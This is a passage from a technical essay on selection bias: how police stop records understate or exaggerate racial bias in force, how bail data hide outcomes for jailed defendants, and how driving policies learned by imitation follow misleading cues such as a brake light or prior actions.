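effect = (force rate in minority stops − force rate in white stops) + ρ × force rate in white stops

In the example, this is (0.20 − 0.25) + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.10. Counting gives the same answer. If the 50 people in group A had been white, officers would have stopped 20 of them and used force on 5. They actually used force on 10, so race accounts for 5 of those 10 cases, or 10% of the 50 stops.

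The simple comparison leaves out the last term, so it understates the effect whenever officers make racial stops and sometimes use force on white people. Recording more details about each stop doesn't help, because the missing term describes stops that would not have happened.

The average effect over everyone in the files is harder to determine because it also depends on what officers would have done to the 20 people in group B if they had belonged to group A. The files show 10 uses of force in group A but not how many came in always-stops. Under the non-severity assumption, at least 4 did, and all 10 could have. Officers would therefore have used force on between 4 and 10 of the people in group B, compared with the actual 5. Adding this difference to the 5 extra cases in group A gives a total effect of 4 to 10 uses of force in 70 stops, or 5.7% to 14.3%. These bounds are sharp, meaning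 that the data and the assumptions allow no narrower range. A larger sample of stops would not tighten them.

All of this assumes ρ is known, but stop files alone are compatible with any value from 0 up to almost 1. Over that range, the estimated effect on the stopped people in group A runs from −5 to nearly +20 percentage points. It changes sign at ρ = 0.2, so a researcher with only the files can't tell which group the officers are biased against.

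### New York's stop files

Knox and colleagues applied the correction to about 5 million pedestrian stops that New York police recorded between 2003 and 2013. The economist Roland Fryer had used the same records in a prominent 2019 study, which found racial bias in lower-level force but not in police shootings.

Knox and colleagues took ρ from two earlier studies. One, by Gelman, Fagan and Kiss, compared stops with the previous year's arrests by race, precinct and type of crime. Knox and colleagues calculated that its results imply that differences in criminality, as measured by those arrests, could not explain 32% of the stops of Black people. That figure is too low if the earlier arrests were themselves biased.

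Goel, Rao and Shroff had compared hit rates, the share of stops in which officers found evidence of the crime they suspected. Suppose, with invented figures, that officers find a weapon in 10% of stops of white people but only 6.6% of comparable stops of Black people. Even if stops made because of race never turned up a weapon, they would have to make up 34% of the stops of Black people to lower the rate that much. The real data also gave a minimum of 34%. The other estimate of ρ is close to this minimum but is probably too low, so their agreement doesn't rule out a much higher ρ.

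| Effect of race on police force | Simple comparison | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Share of force against Black and Hispanic people | 10% | 39% |
| Number of such uses of force | 75,000 | 307,000 |
| Black and Hispanic people handcuffed | 10,000 | 56,000 |
| Extra handcuffings per 1,000 stops, Black people | 3.9 | at least 15.5 |
| Extra handcuffings per 1,000 stops, Hispanic people | 0.4 | at least 13.0 |
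| Extra pushes against a wall per 1,000 stops, Hispanic people | 2.4 | at least 22 |

*Erratum* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) corrected the last figure from 26. In February 2026, *Corrigendum* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2026) reported that, because of a coding error, the researchers' published table of effects per 1,000 stops had used ρ = 0.35 for Black people instead of the stated 0.32. The corrected estimates differ slightly and leave the conclusions unchanged.

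The 15.5 above, from the article's text, already seems to be based on the right value of ρ, 0.32. The correction to the lower bound is ρ times a quantity that is the same for both groups. Based on the Hispanic figures, that quantity is (13.0 − 0.4) / 0.35 = 36, so the Black figure should be about 15.4 with ρ = 0.32 and 16.5 with ρ = 0.35.

The rise from 10% to 39% comes entirely from ρ. On the simple comparison, 90% of the force would still have been used if the people stopped had been white. But if a third of the stops would not have happened, only about two-thirds of that 90%, or 60% of the total, would still have been used. The higher figure adds the force used in stops that would not have happened, so it is not evidence that officers treat people worse after stopping them.

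### When the files are enough

Researchers can study some decisions from selected records without any such correction. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) considers a prosecutor who decides whether to charge people after an arrest. The arrests may be biased, but the prosecutor didn't witness them and works from a case file. A researcher who has the whole file can compare cases that would have looked the same to the prosecutor apart from the person's race.

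Their condition, subset ignorability, requires that among arrested people with the same recorded details, the race the prosecutor perceives is unrelated to the decision she would make if she perceived the person as Black, and also to the decision she would make if she perceived the person as white. The condition fails if she also reads witness statements that the researcher doesn't have and those statements are more common in white people's cases.

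Gaebler and colleagues tested the idea on simulated cases in which the police made biased arrests and wrote biased reports. With the complete file, estimates of the prosecutor's bias matched the true value, no matter how biased the arrests were. Without the police report, the estimates were too low, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value at most 30% of the time.

They then analysed 25,918 real felony arrests in a large US county. Prosecutors charged 51% of the Black people arrested and 50% of the white people. After adjustment for the recorded details, the charging rate for Black people was 0.8 percentage points lower, with a confidence interval that included zero. This suggests little racial bias in charging, provided the data include everything that influenced the prosecutors. The analysis did not test for bias in the arrests.

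Police use of force is different because the same officer usually decides both whether to stop a person and whether to use force. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, replied that subset ignorability would hold in such cases only by coincidence. Even if the race of the person in each encounter were random, officers might stop white people only for assault but minority people for both assault and jaywalking. The condition would then require officers to be exactly as violent towards jaywalkers as towards people committing assault.

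Anti-white stops could restore the balance only if the numbers were exactly right. Suppose officers would use force on a minority person in every assault, 75% of jaywalking cases and 50% of the cases behind anti-white stops. The average is then 83% both for minority stops, if one-third are assaults and two-thirds are jaywalking, and for white stops, if two-thirds are assaults and one-third are anti-white stops. A small change to any of these figures would make the averages differ. Knox and colleagues prove that when the groups also differ before the stop in ways the data don't include, the condition can hold only if the bias from those differences exactly cancels the bias from selection.

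The reply is persuasive about police officers but doesn't undermine the prosecutor example, where the condition follows from what the prosecutor can see and doesn't require a coincidence. The two sides are closer than their exchange suggests. Knox and colleagues accept that the simple comparison of what happens after a stop is sound if nothing unrecorded influences both decisions, and they concede that calling their assumptions "necessary" was imprecise. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge in a later version of their paper that discrimination in officers' use of force is hard to measure.

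### Selection can also exaggerate bias

Knox and colleagues also cite Macartan Humphreys's work on how the statistical bias changes under different assumptions. The non-severity assumption matters most here, because without it the simple comparison can make officers look more biased than they are.

Suppose calm officers use force in 10% of their stops and rough officers in 40%, whatever the person's race. Each kind of officer sees 100 white people and 100 minority people.

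| | Stops by calm officers | Stops by rough officers | Uses of force | Force per stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 40 | 10 | 8 | 16% |
| Minority people | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25% |

The files show a gap of 9 percentage points, although no officer treats people differently by race after stopping them. It arises because rough officers make most of the stops based on race. A researcher using the files to test whether race affects what happens after a stop would wrongly conclude that it does.

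The same comparison still understates the full effect of race on the minority people in the files. If they had been white, officers would have stopped 50 of the 100 and used force on 8 rather than the actual 25, so the effect is 17 percentage points. The lower bounds per 1,000 stops depend on the non-severity assumption, but New York's 39% doesn't, because the formula for this effect doesn't use it.

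### Borrowed denominators

Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2021), in *A Note on Posttreatment Selection in Studying Racial Discrimination in Policing*, avoid both monotonicity and non-severity by bringing in outside data on whom officers meet. They estimate how many times more likely officers are to use force in an encounter with a minority person than in one with a white person:

risk ratio = (force per minority stop / force per white stop) × (minority-to-white ratio among stops / minority-to-white ratio among encounters)

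In the opening example, this is 0.8 × (50/20) / (100/100) = 2, which matches the ratio of the per-encounter rates, 10% and 5%. Using the formula requires knowing the racial mix of encounters but not their total number, which is much harder to find out.

The simple Black-to-white ratio of force per stop in New York was 1.29. When Zhao and colleagues used a population survey of the New York metropolitan area to estimate the mix of encounters, the ratio rose to 13.6. A national survey about contact with the police gave 32.3, or 16.7 when they kept only respondents from large metropolitan areas. The choice of survey changes the estimate far more than sampling error does, since the confidence interval around 13.6 runs only from 12.8 to 14.3.

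Neither survey counts how often officers see people, and the number of residents can be a poor substitute. The precinct that covers Central Park has 25 residents in the census data, but most of the people officers meet there probably live elsewhere. Knox and colleagues distrust population figures for the same reason.

The two corrections also differ greatly in size. If officers make no anti-white stops, the second factor in the formula equals 1/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.32, it is about 1.5, which would raise the ratio from 1.29 to only 1.9. The factor from the New York survey is about 10.5, which corresponds to ρ = 0.9. At that value, officers would have made only one in ten of their stops of Black people if those people had been white.

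Most of this disagreement is about the denominator. The lower ρ comes from within-precinct comparisons that adjust for past arrests, and that adjustment may hide some of the bias. The ratio of 13.6 adjusts for neither location nor behaviour, so it counts the effects of heavier patrols in Black neighbourhoods as effects of officers' decisions about whom to stop. The true ratio may well lie between the two, but it can't be determined from the stop files.

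### Counting the encounters

Knox and colleagues propose counting encounters directly with highway speed cameras, which can photograph passing cars whether or not the police stop them. Researchers could match the number plates to police records and calculate how often officers stop, search or ticket drivers of each race. Under their assumptions, the only extra information researchers need to calculate the average effect of race over all encounters is the number of encounters with each group, broken down by circumstances where necessary. The method would not work for rare events such as shootings, because too few would occur during the study.

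Emergency calls can also serve as the denominator for rates of police force. *Does Race Matter for Police Use of Force?* (Hoekstra and Sloan, 2020) analysed more than two million 911 calls in two cities where dispatchers had no discretion over which officer to send. Each call comes in before the officer decides whether to use force, so the records include calls that ended peacefully. But they omit encounters that officers start themselves on patrol.

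### What a cloned policy needs

Research on police bias asks what would have happened if a person had been of another race. Behaviour cloning has a simpler target, which is what the operator actually did in each kind of situation. It can do without monotonicity, non-severity and ignorability, as long as the system records every engagement and somebody counts the situations:

P(engage | o) = recorded engagements in situations that look like o / all situations that look like o

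Given the counts from the opening example, a clone would stop half of group A and a fifth of group B, as the officers did, instead of everyone it saw. This removes the distortion caused by the recording rule but leaves the officers' bias. A designer who wants a fair policy still has to find and remove that bias, which means answering the harder question about the effect of race.

The approach of Zhao and colleagues also works when nobody knows the total number of situations. If a random sample of camera footage shows that officers see the two groups equally often, then the 50 and 20 stops in the files imply that the stop rate is 2.5 times as high for group A as for group B. This ratio doesn't give either rate, so setting how often the clone acts would still require one more figure.

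An incomplete count still puts bounds on the operator's policy. Suppose a log of 1,000 situations shows that the operator engaged in 180 and declined 720, but her choice in the other 100 is missing. Her true engagement rate is between 18%, if she declined all 100, and 28%, if she engaged in all of them.

A rough estimate of how many people officers saw also helps. If they made 50 stops and saw between 80 and 200 people, they stopped between 25% and 62.5% of them.

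As with the cup films, selection also distorts what a model learns about the intent of other people in the scene, here by a different amount for each group. In the opening example, 20 of every 100 people in each group are doing something serious enough that officers would always stop them. These people make up all 20 of the group B stops in the files, but only 20 of the 50 group A stops. A model trained on the files to recognise dangerous intent would therefore learn to treat everyone in group B and 40% of group A as a threat, when the true figure is 20% for both. Correcting this would require labelled footage of the people officers did not stop, as a headcount alone would not be enough.

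## Bail decisions: outcomes seen only for people who were released

Court files list every defendant who comes before a judge, including those the judge jails, whereas records of police stops leave out the people who weren't stopped. But court files can't show how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) describes how judges in New York City decide whether to release people before trial by predicting whether they would fail to appear in court. That prediction can be checked only for defendants who were released.

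Lakkaraju and colleagues gave this difficulty its name in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A label is the outcome that a model learns to predict, and here the judges' decisions determine which labels exist. Lenders face the same problem because they never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that the problem is called verification bias in medicine, where doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients they suspect are ill.

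The problem is worse when judges use information that is not on file. Suppose 200 defendants have identical files, but half of them come to the hearing with a relative who promises to bring them back. The judge releases those 100 and jails the rest. Of the people released, 10 miss a court date. Of the people jailed, 40 would have missed one if released. A model trained on the observed outcomes predicts a 10% risk for people with this file, but the risk across all 200 is 25%.

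### Contraction

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a way to test a model despite this, called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It requires the judges to see comparable groups of defendants, as they do when a court assigns cases nearly at random. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 people. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss a court date. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 12 do. To compare a risk model with the strict judge, an analyst would:

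1. take the 90 people the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all known;
2. rank them by the model's prediction of risk;
3. remove the riskiest 20, which leaves 70, the same number as the strict judge released;
4. count the missed court dates among those 70.

If 10 of the 20 people removed had missed a court date, 8 of the remaining 70 did.

| Who decides about 100 defendants | Released | Missed a court date |
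|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 70 | 12 |
| Lenient judge, then 20 removed at random | 70 | 14 |
| Lenient judge, then 20 removed by the model | 70 | 8 |

The model chooses better than the strict judge, who chooses better than chance. The model only removes people from a group whose outcomes are known, so the analyst never has to guess an outcome. The comparison is therefore valid even if both judges rely on information that isn't in the files.

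However, the bottom row shows results for a judge and a model working together. The model never had to decide about the 10 people the lenient judge jailed. If the judge jailed them because of something she saw in court, a model working alone might release several of them and do worse than the results in the table. Contraction also can only estimate the effect of jailing more people than the lenient judge did. It can't estimate what would happen if a court released 95 people out of 100, because no judge released that many.

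### The New York study

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied bail decisions in New York City. They trained a model on the age, charges and criminal record of released defendants to predict who would fail to appear in court. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released failed to appear.

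In a simulation, the researchers let the model decide whom to jail. It reduced crime, which in the main analysis meant failure to appear, by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Because the model ranked every defendant, the simulation also needed outcomes for people whom judges had jailed, which the researchers estimated from released people with similar files. If judges are good at spotting risk that isn't recorded in the files, those estimates are too optimistic. The researchers therefore also used the near-random assignment of cases to compare the model with stricter judges, which doesn't require such estimates.

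Judges may also have aims other than the one the model predicts. A judge might release a defendant who is likely to miss a hearing because jail would cost him his job, and a model trained on court appearances would treat the release as a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues raise this objection, giving violent crime and racial inequality as examples. They found that the model could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while reducing racial disparities. These results cover only the aims they could measure, which do not include protecting a defendant's job.

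Rambachan later tested for mistakes in a way that allows for differences in judges' aims. He checked whether a judge's decisions were consistent with accurate predictions under any of a range of ways to weigh the harms of jail against the harms of misconduct. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, he analysed 758,027 New York decisions and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes. The article concludes that algorithms would be 20% more accurate, but the share of judges who make mistakes doesn't measure how much accuracy a court would gain by replacing them. Rambachan stresses that whether the change would be an improvement depends on the goals of the justice system.

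Using information from outside the file doesn't always improve judges' decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the rest did better. The better judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. An imitator that copied all the judges equally would mostly learn from overrides that made decisions worse.

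### Heckman's correction

Economists had worked on a similar problem since the 1970s. They wanted to know what wages women could earn, but they could observe wages only for women who had jobs. Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, which appeared in the journal *Econometrica* in 1979, treated the problem as two linked equations. For bail, they would be:

misconduct: Y = Xβ + U

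release: D = Zγ + V, where the judge releases the person if D > 0

X and Z are recorded facts, β and γ are the weights on them, and U and V stand for everything that the records leave out. If the judge responds to unrecorded signs of danger, U and V are correlated, and the people she releases have lower values of U than average. Heckman assumed that U and V follow a joint normal distribution. If V has a standard deviation of 1, the average misconduct among released people is then

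E(Y | X, Z, released) = Xβ + ρσ × λ, where λ = φ(Zγ) / Φ(Zγ)

Here ρ is the correlation between U and V, σ is the standard deviation of U, φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point, which equals the chance of release. The correction term λ is 0 when release is certain, 0.20 when the chance is 90%, 0.80 at 50% and 1.75 at 10%.

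An ordinary regression on released people leaves out the last term. Heckman therefore treated selection bias as a missing variable, which an analyst can calculate and put back. The analyst first uses all the cases, released and jailed, to estimate the chance of release, then computes λ for each released person and adds it to the misconduct regression. Without λ, anything that affects selection can appear to affect the outcome. In Heckman's example, having children may seem to lower women's wages merely because it affects which women work.

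Suppose a court scores misconduct on a numerical scale, and two judges see comparable defendants. One releases 90% of them, and their average score is 28. The other releases 50%, with an average of 22. Writing m for the average over all defendants and c for ρσ gives

m + 0.20c = 28 and m + 0.80c = 22

so c is −10 and m is 30. The average for all defendants is higher than either judge's released group shows, because both judges jailed people who were more dangerous than their files suggested.

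With only one judge there would be one equation and two unknowns. The correction needs a variable that affects the chance of release but not behaviour after release. If every recorded variable affects both, the analyst can separate the two effects only by relying on the exact shape of λ, and therefore on the assumption of a normal distribution. A judge's leniency is a suitable variable when the court assigns cases nearly at random, because the assignment is then unrelated to the defendant's characteristics. Leniency would no longer be suitable if strict judges also imposed tougher conditions on the people they released, since those conditions could change behaviour.

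The formula also assumes that judges rank defendants in the same order and differ only in their cutoff for release. Real decision-makers can disagree about the order or differ in skill. *Leniency Designs* (2025) cites a study of radiologists by Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, in which differences in skill explained about 40% of the variation in leniency. It also cites a 2026 study by Sigstad, which found that judges on the same panel often disagree about the order, though not by enough to cause much bias. Contraction doesn't need a shared order, because it compares only the totals for comparable groups.

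### What random assignment leaves open

Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, dropped the normal distribution and asked what differences between decision-makers can establish without it. They proved that random assignment alone is not enough to determine the true risk. It also has to be the case that, among people with the same file, the judges' disagreement about a person is unrelated to how risky that person is. The overall failure rate would then be

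(18 − 12) / (90 − 70) = 30%

in the contraction example, which is the failure rate among the extra people the lenient judge released. But this can't be right. If 30 of the lenient judge's 100 defendants would have missed a court date and only 18 of those released did, the other 12 must be among the 10 people she jailed. The condition has failed, most likely because the judges disagreed mainly about risky people and agreed about safe ones.

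Without that condition, the data still give bounds on the overall rate. The lenient judge's cases put it between 18% and 28%. The strict judge's cases only put it between 12% and 42%, so they don't narrow the range further.

Chen and colleagues tested their methods on 10,459 home loans whose outcomes were all known. They assigned each loan at random to one of ten simulated loan officers and hid the outcomes of the loans that the officers rejected. A classifier trained to limit its errors in the worst case allowed by the bounds was more accurate than one trained only on approved loans. Its advantage grew as the officers relied more on information outside the file. Inverse-probability weighting based on the file made little difference. The bounds worked better than the exact formula even when the formula's condition held, perhaps because the formula divides by a quantity that is hard to estimate.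 These gains may differ in size with real loan officers, since the researchers built the hidden information from the part of each outcome that they couldn't predict from the file.

Bounds on the missing outcomes can be enough to justify replacing an algorithm. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study algorithms that affect two groups of people. For certain measures of accuracy and fairness, they show how to check whether some possible set of missing outcomes would make the algorithm in use the best available trade-off. If none would, they construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

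### Several operators in similar situations

In robotics, the equivalent of several judges is several operators who work randomly assigned shifts and so face comparable situations. An eager operator hands over cups in situations where a cautious one would decline, so her recordings include the outcomes of those handovers. Engineers could use contraction to test a model that predicts unwanted handovers. They would remove the eager operator's handovers that the model rates riskiest until her handover rate matched the cautious operator's, then compare the number of unwanted handovers that remained with the cautious operator's number.

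A clone can copy the operator's choice between engaging and declining without the methods from bail research, as long as the system also logs the declined situations. Those methods help judge whether the operator was right to decline. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that exist but are hidden from labels that never exist for people who are turned down. A declined handover involves both. Someone could still find out whether the person wanted the cup, but the arm movements for that handover never took place.

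These methods also need some record of the declined cases. Contraction requires the number of situations each operator faced, and the first step of Heckman's correction requires the details of the situations that operator declined. If the operators had equal shifts, we can still infer a little from files that record only engagements. Suppose the eager operator's files contain 30 handovers to people who were on the phone, and the cautious operator's contain 10. Both operators must have seen at least about 30 such people, so the cautious operator engaged with at most about a third of them. The eager operator may have engaged with all of them.

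None of these methods work for situations that every operator declines, because those situations break the positivity requirement. Chen and colleagues apply that requirement even to types of case that differ only in ways the file doesn't record. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested treating expert agreement as evidence. If experts consistently reject a type of case, the model assumes that the outcome would have been bad. Their later *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) applies the idea to calls to a child-maltreatment hotline, where the outcome is known only if a worker investigates the call. The approach fails when the experts share a bias, because the model can't distinguish that bias from expertise.

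Another option is to ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for patients after cardiac arrest, whose treatment can make it impossible to observe whether they would have recovered. The annotations give a model labels to learn from, but they are opinions, and the experts may make the same errors as the doctors who chose the treatment.

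The alternative is to try some of the cases that everyone declines. A policy that learns from its own experience must do this too, because its choices determine which outcomes get recorded. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes an AI agent with a gate that blocks actions predicted to have little value. If the gate wrongly gives an action a low score, the agent never tries it and the score is never corrected. Adding randomness among the approved actions doesn't help, so the designer has to give every action at least a small chance. For when trials are expensive, *Hidden Tails* (2026) ranks cases by how much uncertainty about the worst outcomes each would remove relative to its cost. A robot team can accept an occasional unwanted cup, but a court would find it much harder to justify releasing, as a test, someone every judge considers dangerous.

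## Driving: policies that follow the wrong cue

Bail judges acted partly on things they saw in court that were not recorded in the case files. Driving data can have the same gap, for example when the camera misses a light that the driver reacted to. A recording can also include a cue that the driver ignored but the policy learns to follow.

### The light on the dashboard

The term causal confusion comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which illustrates it with a thought experiment. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both networks predict the driver's actions well, but only the one with the masked dashboard drives well. The other has learned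 to brake when the light is on, but when it drives, the light comes on only if it has already braked.

To see how training can produce such a policy, suppose a log contains 10,000 moments. A pedestrian steps into the road 100 times and stays there for 20 moments each time, and the driver brakes for exactly those 20. In each image, the light shows whether the driver was braking one moment earlier.

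| | Light off | Light on |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the road (driver brakes) | 100 | 1,900 |
| Road clear (driver does not brake) | 7,900 | 100 |

The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong in 200 moments, or 2%. If the network misreads the road in 3% of images, the rule "brake when there is a pedestrian" is wrong in 300. When the light is off and the network detects a pedestrian, the detection is right 97 times and wrong 237 times, so the best guess is still that the driver isn't braking. A policy that uses both cues and always takes the most likely action would predict 98.4% of the log correctly but never start to brake.

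De Haan and colleagues produced the effect in five simulated tasks: driving a car up a steep hill (MountainCar), making a one-legged robot hop (Hopper), and playing three Atari games. They gave some policies the demonstrator's previous action as an extra input, shown in the Atari games as a small number in the corner of the screen. Policies without this input approached the demonstrator's scores as the number of demonstrations grew, while policies with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policies with the extra input predicted held-out demonstrations better but played worse.

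The evidence in their paper that comes closest to real driving is from an earlier experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the realistic video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's recent path predicted held-out driving more accurately than one that didn't. But the policy without the path drove nearly twice as far, averaging 1.3 interventions instead of 2.9 and 3.4 collisions instead of 6.5, though the collision counts varied widely between runs. The car's recent path is a natural input for a driving policy, and nobody had planted it as a misleading cue.

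### Searching for the right cues

To find out which inputs a policy should use, de Haan and colleagues train one network to imitate the expert from many different subsets of the inputs. They describe each observation with n separate features and draw a random mask, a list of n ones and zeros that keeps some features and blanks out the rest. Each mask stands for a causal graph, a hypothesis about which features influence the expert. The network receives the masked features and the mask itself, and learns to predict the expert's action. It therefore contains 2ⁿ policies, one for each possible mask.

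The next step is to choose among them. In one version, the policy does trial runs with different masks and receives a total score for each run. A linear regression estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the score, and the next trials favour masks with the helpful features. Pong had 30 features, which allow about a billion masks, but the regression needs only one weight per feature. In the other version, the researchers find the states where the masked policies disagree most and ask the expert what to do there.

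On MountainCar and Hopper, tens of trial runs were enough to identify the correct features. On Pong and UpNDown, another Atari game, trial runs brought scores back to the level of policies trained without the misleading number. Asking the expert also worked on MountainCar and Hopper, with far fewer questions than DAgger needed, but it failed on the Atari games.

The method works less well when each feature mixes several things together, because masking then removes useful information along with the misleading cue. Scrambling the MountainCar features lowered the average score after 30 trial runs from −137 to −145, and the score after 20 expert queries from −140 to −165. A bigger obstacle for cars is that somebody must let a possibly confused policy drive the trial runs and then score the result.

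Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, vary the system's starting state to determine which features to mask, without expert queries or scores. Under their assumptions, the method never masks a feature that influences the expert, although it may keep some that don't. They demonstrated it on two simple control problems, balancing a pole and moving a jointed arm.

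### Cars that stay stopped

A car waiting at a red light should stay still for nearly the whole wait. A policy can learn from this that a stopped car should remain stopped. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) call this the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. They trained policies in the CARLA driving simulator on demonstrations from a program that knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian.

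A run counted as an inertia failure if the car stood still with no throttle for at least the last 8 seconds before time ran out. These failures became more common as the training data grew. In most conditions, policies trained on 10 hours of driving did better than those trained on 50 or 100, probably because the extra hours came from the same town and added little variety.

The policy needs to know the car's speed to decide whether to accelerate or brake, and a single image doesn't show it, so masking the speed reading isn't a good solution. Codevilla and colleagues instead trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image as well as choose an action. This encourages the network to represent visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as a clear road or a green light, so it depends less on the speed reading.

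In a new town with new weather, the change raised the share of successful runs from 66% to 90% on empty roads, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars still failed to pull away. The results in traffic are also uncertain, because success rates could change by about 40% when the researchers retrained the same network from a different random start.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a closely related failure, the copycat problem. A policy that receives several recent images can often work out the demonstrator's last action from them and repeat it. If a driver brakes for 300 moments at a red light and then accelerates for 300, repeating the last action is correct at every moment except when the light changes, but a car driven this way never leaves the junction. The problem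 arises when the demonstrator's actions change slowly and the policy can recover earlier actions from its inputs.

Wen and colleagues tested this on six simulated robot bodies, using trained programs as the expert demonstrators. The clones trained on these demonstrations received the joint positions at the last two time steps but not the speeds. The researchers then used a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine. Its errors were 3 to 38 times smaller for the clones than for the experts, which suggests that the clones were largely continuing what they had just done.

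Their remedy splits the policy into an encoder network that summarises the observations and a decoder network that chooses the action from the summary. They train a third network, the adversary, to predict the previous action from the summary, and they train the encoder to make this prediction difficult. Removing everything about the previous action would also remove information needed to choose the current one, because the two are usually similar. The adversary therefore also receives the current action, so the encoder learns to remove only what the two actions don't share. A further penalty limits how much information the summary can carry.

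| Simulated body | Ordinary clone | With the remedy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Walker2d | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| Humanoid | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −64 | −54 | −10 |

Higher scores are better in every row. On Hopper, a version with the adversary but without the information penalty scored 683, compared with 293 for the ordinary clone, even though its error in predicting held-out demonstrations was more than ten times as large. A developer who chose between them by held-out error, the usual check, would pick the lower-scoring policy.

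In five of the six tasks, ordinary clones did better with two time steps than with one, so copying the previous action removed only part of the benefit of the extra observations. The remedy relies on knowing in advance that the previous action is the misleading cue. Wen and colleagues report that it brought no significant improvement in tasks with camera images, which most driving policies use as input.

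### Is the problem causal?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that these failures are cases of covariate shift, where the policy encounters situations in different proportions than in its training data. Feedback makes the shift worse. When a policy brakes by mistake, the braking becomes part of its next input and leads it to brake again.

They particularly object to the word "confounder". De Haan and colleagues use it for the previous state and action, which influence the current observation. But the policies in their tests could observe everything that influenced the expert, so there was no hidden influence. With unlimited data covering every situation, and a network able to represent the expert's rule, a clone would learn to act correctly even with the dashboard light in view.

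The invented log supports this argument. The policy relies on the light only because the network misreads too many images. If the network misread less than 1.25% of them instead of 3%, its pedestrian detections would be right more often than wrong even when the light was off, and the policy would brake on time.

The two diagnoses lead to different remedies. If the policy relies on the wrong cue, the remedy is to find that cue and remove it from the inputs. The policy should then work however the light behaves, even in ways that never occurred in the recordings. If the problem is covariate shift, the policy can keep all its inputs but needs to be trained on situations in the proportions it will meet.

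Spencer and colleagues propose doing this with a simulator. They run the current policy, estimate how often it reaches each kind of situation, and weight the original demonstrations accordingly. They then train a new policy and repeat the process, without needing new labels from the expert.

Suppose the simulator runs the policy that never starts to brake, and pedestrians appear as often and for as long as before.

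| Situation | Moments in the driver's log | Moments when the policy drives | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, light off | 100 | 2,000 | 20 |
| Pedestrian, light on | 1,900 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear road, light off | 7,900 | 8,000 | 1.01 |
| Clear road, light on | 100 | 0 | 0 |

With these weights, pedestrian detections made while the light is off count as 1,940 correct and about 240 wrong. The new policy therefore brakes, even though its vision is no better.

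The largest weight, C, which is 20 here, also appears in their guarantee. An ordinary clone's extra loss over T steps can be as high as TCuε, where ε is its error rate on the demonstrations and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the loss. This extra loss can't exceed the older limit of T²ε. For 100 steps, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and u = 1, the limit is 2. Accurate reweighting lowers it to 0.1, the same as if errors didn't compound.

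If the policy reaches a situation that the driver never faced, the positivity requirement is again violated, so C is infinite and reweighting fails. Spencer and colleagues accept that an expert then has to provide new labels, unless the network can learn the expert's rule exactly.

The published evidence doesn't settle the dispute. In de Haan's tests, some policies with the misleading input caught up when they had more demonstrations, as Spencer and colleagues would expect. Codevilla's cars stalled more often with more data, but this counts against Spencer and colleagues only if the extra data covered many more situations, and 100 hours in one town may cover few more than 10 do. Spencer and colleagues also report that plain cloning came close to the expert on most of seven standard control tasks. They repeated some experiments in which other researchers, including de Haan, had found that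 cloning did badly, and got reasonable results with better training and different networks. However, cloning did so well that the tests could show little advantage for reweighting.

I think Spencer and colleagues are right that nothing in de Haan's tests was hidden from the learner, but what the problem is called matters less than they suggest. Both sides agree that the policy relies on a cue that no longer predicts the correct action once the policy takes control. Removing the cue suits the dashboard light, which a driver doesn't need. Reweighting seems better suited to the inertia problem, where the policy needs the speed reading but relies on it too much.

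### Gaze, masks and a new version of the problem

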